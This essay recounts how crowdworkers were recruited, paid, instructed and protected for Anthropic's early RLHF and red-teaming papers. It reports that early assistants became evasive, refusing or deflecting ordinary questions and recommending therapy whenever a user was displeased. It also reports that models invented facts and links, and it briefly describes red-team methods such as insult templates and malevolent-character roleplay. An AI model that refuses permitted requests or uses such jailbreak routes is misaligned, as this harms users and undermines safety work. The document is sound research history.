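# Crowdworkers in Anthropic's early RLHF papers, 2021 to 2022: Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Surge AI

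## What the crowdworkers were hired to do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of replies from a model, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give replies that the second one scores highly. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published two papers that relied on such judgements from crowdworkers, who take small jobs online by the task or by the hour. These crowdworkers chatted with a model and judged its replies.

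*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes training a general-purpose chat assistant on workers' choices and then having workers test the result. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly 39,000 deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful replies. This practice, called red teaming, helps a model's makers measure and reduce its failures. The team released the attempts as a public dataset in August 2022. The two papers share many authors, and both teams hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Upwork. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, worked with Anthropic on other papers.

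*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) set out the aim of the work. It called an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, without padding, and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues conceded that these criteria are all at least somewhat subjective, and that ideas of harm vary across people and cultures.

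That subjectivity is the main reason for hiring people. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For example, most people can tell which of two condolence letters is kinder, though hardly anyone could write down a rule for it. The team chose ordinary conversation as the task because it is familiar and almost any text-based work can be done through it. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They also asked workers to reward honesty, but expected other techniques to teach it better because many sources of truth do not depend on human judgement.

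Earlier tests by Askell and colleagues also gave a reason to ask crowdworkers for comparisons instead of example answers for a model to copy. On tasks where answers vary in quality by degree, such as summarization, a model that learned from ranked pairs did far better than one that imitated the good example in each pair. On tasks where answers either pass or fail, such as writing code to pass a test, the two methods performed about equally well. Helpfulness seems much closer to summarization, since answers can be more or less helpful.

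### One conversation, step by step

Workers wrote messages in a chat window, which could be tasks, questions or anything else that interested them. Each message got two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one using a row of buttons that also recorded how strong the preference was. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. For example, a worker might paste in a covering letter, ask for a shorter version and choose between two, then ask for a warmer tone and choose between two revisions of the version they had picked. A typical conversation included about four of these choices.

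Each choice steers the conversation and creates a record that researchers call a comparison, which contains the dialogue up to the worker's latest message, the two candidate replies, and which one the worker chose. A conversation with four choices yields four comparisons, each with a longer dialogue than the last. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker had pressed one of the buttons for the weakest preferences. They weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference.

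Replies A and B could come from the same model or from two different ones. When the models differed, each choice also counted as a win for one over the other, and enough of these wins gave a ranking of the models. Askell and colleagues had already used the interface this way in 2021, collecting about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models and shuffling which model appeared as A.

The red-team version worked almost identically, except that the worker tried to provoke a harmful reply and chose the more harmful of the two. Ganguli and colleagues explained that a language model's output varies between attempts, so showing two replies doubles the chances of catching a harmful one at each turn.

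### From choices to a trained assistant

The comparisons went into a preference model. This is a language model with an extra output that assigns a single number, the score, to a reply in its context. During training the preference model receives both replies from a comparison, and the training procedure penalises it according to the formula

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

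where $r_{\text{good}}$ is the score of the preferred reply and $r_{\text{bad}}$ the score of the other. If the two scores are equal, the penalty is about 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred reply leads by one point, and rises to 1.31 when it trails by one. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to line up with what the workers chose.

The same arithmetic turns a gap in scores into a forecast. If one reply scores $d$ points more than another, the predicted probability that a worker will prefer it is

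$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If $d = 1$, then $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 divided by 1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The penalty above is the negative logarithm of this probability for the choice the worker made. Bai and colleagues also expressed the gaps in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 3 on its own doesn't show whether a reply is good.

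Preference models trained only on helpfulness data predicted percentages that closely matched the workers' choices on conversations the models had not seen. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The formula also adds score gaps together. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, it puts A four points ahead of C and predicts a 98% preference. Bai and colleagues expected the true gap to be smaller, because human preferences need not fit a single scale.

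The preference model also learned from data that didn't come from the workers. Before training on their choices, it was trained on ordinary text and then on comparisons that the researchers built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. Askell and colleagues had introduced that middle stage to get more out of small sets of human judgements, which are expensive to collect. It used millions of pairs, far more than the workers ever produced.

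Reinforcement learning is the final step. The researchers took the dialogues from the comparisons, removed the replies, and had the assistant write a new reply to each. The preference model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring replies became more likely. A small penalty discouraged the assistant from drifting too far from where it started:

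$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - 0.001 \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's output has moved from the original model's. The distance typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than a tenth of a point, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary.

The workers' messages were used twice, first as the context for comparing the assistant's responses and then as prompts for reinforcement learning. There were too few for the second use, so Bai and colleagues supplemented 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations with 369,000 generated by a language model, which was shown about ten good human examples at a time. Nearly three quarters of the prompts in reinforcement learning were therefore machine-generated, though the reward was still based on human judgements.

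### How much data, and from which models

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three batches, each with a better class of model on the other side of the chat window.

| Batch | Models the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The first model, before any human feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The first model, with a preference model picking its best replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
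| Online | RLHF models, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | none |

The first model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Askell and colleagues had written 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant behaves politely and accurately. They then trained the model to respond as if that text always came before the conversation, a technique they called context distillation. The model had not been trained on crowdworkers' choices, so the base batch records how people judged an assistant that had learned how to behave only from examples.

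Rejection sampling improves on that without retraining the assistant. The assistant writes several replies to the same message, usually 16 in this project, a preference model scores them, and the worker sees only the highest-scoring ones. The preference model for this batch was trained on the base data, so workers' early choices affected which replies later workers saw. Later workers spent their time on finer distinctions between fairly good replies.

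In the last phase, the researchers trained an assistant with RLHF, collected new comparisons from workers who used it, and trained a new preference model and a new assistant on the old and new data combined. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. The word "online" is a little misleading, because they retrained the models from an earlier starting point each time instead of updating one model continuously. In this phase, Upwork workers could also edit a reply, and the researchers then recorded the edited version as better than the original. Edits affected less than 10% of the online data.

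The weekly cycle was meant to make preference models more reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. Reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards those scores, and better assistants would supply the missing examples. The new comparisons were harder for the preference model to predict. Bai and colleagues found that their final model agreed with the workers' choices 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data.

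Bai and colleagues tested whether the harder data helped by training two assistants on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the base batch, and the other used an even mixture of all three batches. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come merely from having more data. However, the pool of workers changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved, so some of the gain may have come from better workers.

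The harmlessness column is much more lopsided. Of 44,000 comparisons, 42,000 came from the first model and none from the RLHF models, so the preference model learned about harm almost entirely from the replies of an assistant that had never had any feedback.

### The red-team conversations

For the second paper, Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 conversations between November 2021 and June 2022, each an attack on an assistant by a single worker. The workers faced four types of assistant: a plain language model with one example conversation, a model with the 14-conversation prompt, a rejection-sampling model and an RLHF model. Each type came in three sizes. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. Each public record contains a transcript, the worker's own rating of the attack's success and a harmlessness score from a preference model,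 whereas the first paper's data consist of pairs of replies.

The harmlessness comparisons in the first paper came from red-team attacks on the largest prompted model. That model drew 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, while no other combination of type and size drew more than 3,081. Ganguli and colleagues collected so many there because they needed the workers' choices from those conversations to train the harmlessness side of the preference model. At about four comparisons per conversation, the first paper's 42,000 comparisons would require only about 10,500 conversations, fewer than the 17,739 attacks. Red-team collection continued for two months after the April paper, which would account for at least part of the difference.

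The rest of the red-team data comes from workers' attacks on the rejection-sampling and RLHF assistants, which were built using that preference model. The second dataset therefore contains both material for the safety training and tests of its results, and some of the same workers may have contributed to both.

This affects how to read the second paper's best-known result, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow. The trend appears in harmlessness scores from the preference model, and Ganguli and colleagues noted that they had explicitly trained the RLHF assistants to do well on that measure. They found no clear trend with model size in the workers' own ratings of how well their attacks had worked.

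## Finding, choosing and paying the workers

Anthropic's researchers hired and managed the workers for both 2022 papers themselves, through MTurk and Upwork. On MTurk, a customer posts small tasks at a fixed price, and workers who meet the entry conditions choose which to take. On Upwork, a customer hires particular freelancers and can pay them by the hour. Surge AI is a managed service. The customer describes the work, and Surge finds, trains and pays the workers. The earliest dated evidence that Anthropic used Surge comes from November 2022, after the company had collected the data for both papers.

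### Choosing people by how they wrote

Bai and colleagues started with US-based MTurk workers who held the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers it considers reliable. They also tried the general MTurk population and workers in other countries, and saw considerably lower quality. They only spot-checked the work, so this is weak evidence about workers elsewhere. Hiring only in the United States probably affected the assistant. When the researchers asked one model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it answered with US law and US public opinion. They thought this was likely a result of training in English by US workers.

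About 20 prolific MTurk workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers evaluated only those workers, reading their conversations and judging how sophisticated and varied the conversations were. They put the workers who did well on a list of "select" workers and kept them on for the rest of the project. They also banned a small number of people for very poor work.

This was an unusual way to pick people whose most important job was choosing between two replies. Labelling projects often give all workers some of the same items and compare their answers with the researchers' own. That was hard to do here because each worker had a different conversation. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting discussions would also be better judges of replies, and writing was much easier to check by eye.

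One of the researchers' experiments counts against the guess that good writers are reliably good judges. They had workers rate each other's conversations, and considered using workers' performance as raters to identify who held good conversations. The results agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks. But the ratings were noisy, partly because workers who raised difficult topics faced harder choices, on which raters agreed with them less often.

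The select group had about 30 people, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, where the researchers did similarly light vetting. The researchers regularly gave this group high-priority tasks and messaged its members every day on Slack, where workers reported bugs and slow models.

A larger pool of MTurk workers worked less regularly and mainly did red teaming. They appear to be the same people who attacked the models in the August paper, since both papers report a survey of 115 workers with identical counts for gender, age and education.

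### Most of the data came from a few people

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but their crowd was small. If 20 people made 80% of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, each made about 4,700 choices. The figure is rough because the pool changed during the project, but it shows how much one person's taste could affect the data. The researchers also suspected that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations, since they had asked workers not to repeat themselves.

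The red team was larger, but its work was also unevenly divided. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, and about 50 of them produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 attacks each, compared with roughly 28 for the others.

Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies, which could have distorted the comparison between models if the best attackers had faced one type more often. Ganguli and colleagues found that their main results held in a statistical model that accounted for each worker's ability, the harmfulness of the plan the worker had written beforehand, and the marketplace the worker came from.

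That check doesn't help with attacks that nobody thought of. The data contained no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. In informal testing, the researchers also succeeded by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the dataset. A larger group of regular contributors might have found this method, though Ganguli and colleagues put more emphasis on bringing in people with specialist knowledge.

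Other projects relied on a few people too. For *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on training a model to answer questions by searching the web, OpenAI used 56 contractors, and the top five provided about half of the data. OpenAI selected its contractors more strictly, giving candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checking their work by hand. For comparison tasks, the researchers also completed about 100 themselves, gave the same ones to every worker, and tracked how often the answers agreed.

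### What the pay came to

Ganguli and colleagues paid MTurk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour, and two sets paid $15 to $19. Upwork workers got $20 an hour. California's minimum wage in 2022 was $15 an hour.

An MTurk worker's hourly earnings depended heavily on speed:

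| Average time per conversation | Sets per hour | Earnings at $7.50 a set | Earnings at $9.50 a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2 | $15.00 | $19.00 |
| 4 minutes | 3 | $22.50 | $28.50 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | $45.00 | $57.00 |

Bai and colleagues wrote that they tried to pay all workers "significantly above the minimum wage in California", whereas Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they paid "at or above" it. The published rates fit "at or above" better. At the lowest rate, an MTurk worker who completed two sets an hour earned exactly the minimum, and one who took longer than six minutes per conversation earned less. The Upwork rate was a third above the minimum, which supports Bai and colleagues' claim for that group.

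The claims may also cover different work. The April statement included the helpfulness tasks, which may have paid more, but Bai and colleagues published no rates for them. They also reported increasing the price of tasks that used the rejection-sampling models, after workers pointed out that these models were slow. They often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems. Both adjustments would have raised earnings. Without them, a slow model lowers hourly earnings only for workers paid by the task.

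These rates were high for MTurk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) estimated that the median worker earned about $2 an hour and that only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A rate of $15 an hour is more than seven times that median, though the study's records were several years older than Anthropic's project and its estimate counted some unpaid time, such as work on tasks that people started and abandoned.

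The total cost is consistent with the published rates. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more. The 38,961 conversations make about 7,800 sets of five, which would cost about $58,000 at the lowest MTurk rate and $74,000 at the highest. This estimate treats every conversation as piecework, although Upwork workers wrote some for hourly pay. If the true cost was near the stated minimum, workers would have earned close to the lowest rate for most sets.

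The 50 most prolific workers didn't make a living from red teaming. At MTurk rates, a worker earned roughly $930 to $1,180 for 620 attacks, over a collection period of about eight months.

Worker pay was a small part of the project's budget. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineering time and computing brought the total cost to at least ten times what the workers were paid. On that estimate, doubling their pay would have added at most about 10% to the total.

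### How piecework affected the conversations

The select group contained similar numbers of MTurk and Upwork workers, but the MTurk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of its comparisons each week. The average MTurk worker therefore produced about four to six times as many as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues said this was because MTurk workers chose to take on more work and were paid by the piece, which encouraged quicker conversations, but they did not measure how much each factor contributed.

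A fixed price gives workers little reason to think longer about a close choice or ask a demanding follow-up question, although quicker conversations are not necessarily worse. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They kept using both marketplaces, getting more careful work from Upwork and faster work from Mechanical Turk.

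The red-team task had a more obvious weakness, which was that workers earned as much for a short attack as for a long one. They were paid per set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns per conversation but did not enforce a strict limit, and most conversations had between one and four turns.

Some workers were even faster because they reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed the group and the letter each time. With ten groups and 26 letters, a worker could produce 260 attacks from this template and would earn between $390 and $494 at the published rates.

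Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the incentive on MTurk to complete as many tasks as possible in the time available. It was a sensible response to how the workers were paid. But it means the dataset's 38,961 attacks represent a smaller number of distinct ideas. The researchers warned that many of the template attacks are redundant, but did not report how many there were. Each public record has an anonymous worker number and a label showing whether the person came from Upwork, so other researchers can look for repetition by worker and by marketplace.

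With hourly pay, a customer may instead pay for slow work. Anthropic limited that risk by keeping the Upwork group small and staying in daily contact with it. Anthropic also used hourly pay to protect the people who reviewed harmful conversations.

### Where Surge AI comes in

Edwin Chen, who had led AI and engineering teams at several large technology companies, founded Surge AI in 2020. In a post in *Surge* that November, Chen (2020) offered customers either a labelling workforce or software for managing their own. OpenAI was an early customer, and Surge was supplying it with human feedback before Anthropic published either of its 2022 papers. For *WebGPT*, OpenAI began with ten contractors from Upwork and then expanded through Surge, and 46 Surge contractors eventually provided about three quarters of the data.

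There is no sign that Surge AI supplied the data for those papers. Ganguli and colleagues do not mention Surge, and say they collected their data directly from the workers, through an interface they built and ran on MTurk. Bai and colleagues name only MTurk and Upwork when describing how they recruited workers, and do not mention Surge in their acknowledgements or list of contributions.

In an undated marketing case study, Surge AI praises Anthropic's April paper, then says that Anthropic had found it laborious to recruit skilled people and difficult to build quality controls. According to Surge, Anthropic tried several labelling platforms, found them lacking, and turned to Surge after hearing about its work for other AI companies. Surge doesn't claim there that its workers produced the data for the April paper, though a reader could easily conclude that they did.

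Parts of Surge's account are plausible. Bai and colleagues did describe trouble measuring the quality of workers' judgements, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and a senior author of both papers, endorses Surge in the case study. But Surge wrote the case study to win customers, and also claims that low-quality data from other companies often sets AI developers back by years. Bai and colleagues reported that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls.

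The case study doesn't establish when the partnership began either. It mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, so Surge AI wrote it after that. In a later version, Surge AI replaced "Claude" with "Claude 3", a model from 2024, and left the rest almost unchanged.

The earliest dated evidence that Anthropic and Surge worked together is *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues), which appeared in November 2022. It lists Chen and two other Surge employees, Craig Pettit and Scott Heiner, as co-authors. One of the paper's two tests used exam questions updated on 30 August 2022, so at least some of the Surge participants' work came after that date, and after red-team collection had ended in June. Anthropic and Surge may have worked together earlier without publishing anything about it.

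Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could use an unreliable AI assistant to answer questions that were too hard for them alone. They needed careful work from a few people, and had Surge qualify, train and pay them. Ten people, in two groups of five, each answered 100 questions with the assistant's help before answering more without it. Surge paid at least $20 an hour for active work, about the same as Anthropic had paid on Upwork.

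Participants received no direct reward for correct answers, but Bowman and colleagues thought they all made a serious effort. Each sent the researchers several pages of questions and comments. The researchers excluded the results of one person in each group who did very well without the assistant, because the experiment required people who needed help. The paper thanks its Surge participants by name, which neither earlier paper did for its crowdworkers.

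This is good evidence that Surge could supply capable and engaged people, but it doesn't show they would have produced better data for the earlier papers. Ten people who worked closely with researchers on 100 questions each had a very different job from hundreds of people producing tens of thousands of conversations. The same three Surge employees also co-authored another Anthropic paper in December 2022, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*.

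Researchers did not always pay Surge by the hour. *DOC* (2022), a paper on story-writing by language models, describes two ways of buying work from the company. For one experiment, the researchers paid workers $1.20 per judgement and aimed for about $20 an hour. For another, they paid Surge $1,000 to set up the task and supply 20 people for 30 to 45 minutes each. At $20 an hour, the workers would have received $200 to $300 of that in total, but the paper does not report their share. One disadvantage of a managed service is that a customer can know the total price without knowing what the workers earn.

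### Surge's workers and Anthropic's standards since 2025

Surge has since become much larger. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a company profile from a venture capital firm, Surge has more than a million labellers and has helped train Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

On 20 May 2025 a Surge AI worker filed a proposed class action against the company in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The suit alleges that Surge deliberately misclassified its employees as independent contractors. California employees have rights to a minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks, and the suit claims that Surge saved a great deal of money by not providing them. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the worker, gives the court as the Superior Court in San Francisco (*Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers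 in Labor Law Class Action*).

The dispute concerns more than the hourly rate, because a worker can earn $20 for each hour of active work and still have no right to overtime or paid breaks. The phrase "active work" also makes it unclear whether Surge pays for time spent training or waiting for tasks. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's MTurk rates, which cover only completed sets.

In May 2025 Anthropic also published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' training and safety. In it, the company wrote that it works only with data-work platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay and are committed to safe working practices wherever their workers live. Its contracts with those platforms contain the detailed standards for workers' wellbeing. The card gives no hourly rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the kind of calculation that the August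 2022 paper allows.

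## What the workers were told, and how they were protected

Bai and colleagues say that workers mostly followed their own intuitions, which fairly describes the red-team task. For the helpfulness task, the researchers also wrote a page of specific rules, with worked examples of good and bad replies.

### The helpfulness rules

Workers saw short instructions in a pop-up window when they opened the chat interface, and the helpfulness version linked to the longer page. The researchers used "more helpful and honest" to mean a reply that made a thoughtful attempt to help, or asked for information that would make it easier to help later. They wanted the assistant to behave like a friend or an expert, sympathizing with someone in a difficult personal situation and giving a concise answer to someone with a practical question. It also had to politely refuse requests for help with something clearly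 wrong.

The firmest rules were about honesty. The researchers warned workers that the assistant often made up facts, websites and statistics, and sometimes pretended to be a person who could look something up or ask a colleague. They told workers never to reward either behavior.

In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. One reply quotes $317 for 8 October. The researchers called this terrible, because the assistant had no access to fares and didn't know the date. They praised a reply that admitted this, suggested a search engine and guessed at a few hundred dollars. A third reply explained only that the assistant couldn't search the internet and so couldn't help. The researchers considered it good but less helpful.

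The reply the researchers praised also put the journey at roughly 2,000 miles, but Dallas is a little over 700 miles from Atlanta. They apparently missed this error in their own example, even though the same page warned workers about false numbers. The error is small, but it shows how easily a reader can miss a plausible but wrong figure when the rest of a reply is good.

Workers were told to press a button near the middle of the row if both replies were equally good or bad, and especially if both had serious problems. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences, so workers could keep a bad pair out of the training data, but only if they noticed the problem. If both replies contained invented links, a worker who didn't check them might strongly prefer the friendlier reply. The preference model would then be trained with a reply containing a fake link as the better example.

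The researchers told workers to fact-check specific claims but did not expect them to check much. They found that workers often preferred replies with dead links, which a single click would have exposed. Paying by the task probably discouraged checking. The models still became somewhat more honest, and Bai and colleagues thought this was presumably because workers had been told that "lying isn't helpful". They did not compare these workers with others who had not received the rule.

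The workers chose the topics and decided how to weigh warmth against brevity, for example, but the researchers had already decided how to treat invented facts, needless chatter and claims to be human. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack.

Partway through the project, the researchers sent the select workers a longer message with ideas for conversations. It suggested asking the assistant to summarise a long document, write something paragraph by paragraph, or admit that it was an AI. It also suggested requests that only seemed bad, such as turning an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one, to help separate helpfulness from harmlessness in the data.

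The same message widened the meaning of harm. It encouraged workers to ask nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, to see whether the assistant corrected them. On important subjects, workers could count a factual error as harmful, at least if the assistant stated it confidently. Only the select group received this message, so they may have judged harm more broadly than the larger MTurk pool did. Neither public dataset shows which workers received it.

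### The red-team instructions

The red-team task was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Workers read a warning and agreed to the terms, then briefly described how they planned to attack. They talked to the assistant for about four turns, choosing the more harmful of two replies each time. At the end they rated their success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Most ratings were near 0 or 4, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

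Ganguli and colleagues gave workers a brief list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They considered "harmful" a complex and subjective idea, so they left it undefined and let workers decide what it meant through their choices.

This openness produced some attacks the researchers had not expected, including a small group of conversations in which workers tried to get misinformation in subtle ways and another about animal abuse. When reviewers later sorted a sample using 20 topic labels, they often chose "Other", which suggests that a fixed list of harms would also have missed some.

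Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, but this left gaps, such as a lack of attacks involving computer code. They could have mentioned in the instructions that such attacks were possible. They were unsure how much guidance to give, and suggested combining open-ended attacks with a prepared list of harms.

### Why workers chose the worse reply

Each choice workers made moved the conversation in a better direction in the helpfulness task and a worse one in the red-team task. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to trick the assistant fully and explore how badly it could behave, which suited Anthropic's other research on harm. In early versions of the red-team task, workers instead chose the least harmful reply while attacking the assistant, and some found this so confusing that they made mistakes.

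Using these conversations to teach good behaviour caused a problem. Suppose a worker asks for help robbing a bank, and one reply refuses while the other offers a vague tip. The worker picks the tip, and the conversation continues from there. For training, the researchers treat the refusal as the better reply, which teaches something useful. But at the next turn, both new replies follow an assistant that has already started to help, so the one treated as better may only be less bad.

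Each conversation had about four comparisons, so roughly three quarters of the data came from these later turns. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looked like. The data taught the assistant what to avoid but little about what to do instead.

The easiest way for the assistant to avoid harm was to say it couldn't answer. It only had to recognise a risky request, which is much simpler than giving useful help. During reinforcement learning, its harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the workers' data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to improve. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

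Traces of this remained in the replies that Bai and colleagues published. When asked how to "get rid of homeless people", their assistant replied that it didn't understand the question. Google's LaMDA, another chat model, objected to the idea and suggested offering help. The assistant's reply was probably not an unlucky example, because Bai and colleagues generated 17 replies to each question and published the one their preference model ranked in the middle.

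Helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict to some degree whatever the workers chose, since an assistant that helps with everything will help with harmful things. Preference models trained mainly on one type of data did much worse than chance on the other. The red-team data made the conflict worse because it contained so few replies that were both safe and useful. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that behaved more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the person to drop it.

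Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. For future projects, the researchers recommended reversing their approach and having workers mainly choose the reply that takes the conversation in a better direction. They planned to do this themselves, with clearer instructions to avoid the earlier confusion.

Eight months later, Anthropic published a different solution in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A language model judged which of two replies was less harmful, using one of 16 written principles each time, and produced about 183,000 comparisons. People still judged helpfulness, and the researchers still used crowdworkers' attacks as prompts, but they no longer needed the workers' judgements of harm. The new assistant was almost never evasive, though too much training led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared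 for". The researchers, rather than the workers, now defined harm, using principles they said they had chosen in an ad hoc way.

Bai and colleagues gave a slightly different explanation for the evasive replies in the December paper. They wrote that they had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, which probably favoured evasion, and added in a footnote that asking for the more harmful reply may also have contributed. These instructions are opposites, but neither gave workers a particular reason to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. Following the April advice would therefore probably not have been enough unless workers also knew what a good refusal looked like.

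For new tests of the finished models, the researchers told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. The gap in harmlessness between assistants trained with and without the red-team data was much smaller than in April. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, which counted against evasive assistants. This is plausible, but they had also switched from MTurk and Upwork to Surge AI workers and improved the underlying models, so the instruction may not account for the whole change.

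### How Anthropic tried to protect the workers

Red teaming exposes people to unpleasant material, including discussions of violence, abuse and self-harm. Ganguli and colleagues read research on content moderators and interviewed people who had worked on moderators' safety at large technology companies. They applied what they learned to both the red-team task and the Review Task, in which Upwork workers rated and labelled conversations that other people had written.

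In the red-team task, workers chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their personal tolerance for risk. The researchers also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk, limiting their time on the task and switching to less harmful work. Anthropic also had a helpfulness task and often invited red-teamers to move to it.

Reviewers had less control over what they read, so the researchers gave them more protection:

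| | Red-team task | Review Task |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | 307 MTurk workers and 17 Upwork workers | Upwork workers only |
| Warning about harmful content | Yes | Yes |
| Control over content | Workers chose their topics | Workers could preview a conversation and skip it |
| Pay | Per set on MTurk, hourly on Upwork | Hourly |
| Slack contact with researchers | Select workers | All reviewers |
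| Published well-being results | None | 49 survey responses |

The previews showed part of the harmful text, so reviewers could decide whether to open the rest. On Slack they could ask questions, share interesting conversations and talk about things other than work. The researchers set this up because their interviewees had stressed the value of a supportive group.

The interviewees had also recommended paying for time, because quotas add to the stress of harmful material. Ganguli and colleagues followed this advice for the Review Task, but most red-teamers did piecework on MTurk. Choosing their own topics gave these workers some protection, though they still had to read whatever the assistant wrote and pick the worse of two replies each time.

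The researchers told red-teamers that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details, which may have made it harder for them to get support. The researchers also suggested chatting with a friend during breaks, but a worker who kept the details confidential could not have told the friend much about what was upsetting them.

### The well-being survey and ethical review

The researchers asked reviewers how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average for "upset" was 0.31, and "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" each averaged 0.24. The highest average was 1.73, for "attentive".

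These averages are reassuring, but they are consistent with a few bad experiences. An average of 0.31 across 49 responses totals about 15 points, which could come from 15 responses of 1, or from three responses of 4 and one of 3. The positive ratings were modest too, with "inspired" averaging 0.92. The evidence that people enjoyed the work comes mostly from their comments, such as "These tasks are so fun".

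The survey was optional. The researchers first planned to send it after every 100 conversations, but instead they posted it by hand on Slack and got sporadic responses. Anyone who found the work upsetting and left would have had fewer chances to answer. Reviewers may also have wanted to please the people who gave them work, even though the researchers removed identifying details from the responses.

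Ganguli and colleagues wrote that red-team members enjoyed the task without significant negative emotions, citing surveys and informal feedback. But the only survey results they published came from the best-protected workers, the Upwork reviewers, who had hourly pay, previews and close contact with the researchers. These results are weak evidence about the hundreds of MTurk workers who attacked the models under different conditions.

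Ethical review was informal and internal. The researchers said they read the relevant literature, consulted experts, tried the tasks themselves and revised the interface as they went. They did not report approval from an institutional review board, the type of committee universities use to review research on people.

The researchers asked workers for consent. They told red-teamers that Anthropic might publish their conversations without their names, and warned them not to include personal information. Ganguli and colleagues said only that workers could contact the team by email or Slack if they later wanted to withdraw consent.

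### How this compares with later practice

Later research suggests that Anthropic's warnings were more careful than many, although there was still no common standard to judge them by. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks with sensitive content, 17 of whom had used MTurk. Some gave explicit warnings about hate speech or likely emotional effects. Others used vague phrases or keywords, partly because they feared that a clear warning would put workers off or bias their answers. Anthropic had less reason to worry about bias, since red-teamers needed to know that they were looking for harmful replies.

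A formal ethics review might not have changed much. All the academics in these interviews said their review boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Company projects often were not subject to such reviews, and some designers at companies with guidelines expected no consequences for ignoring them.

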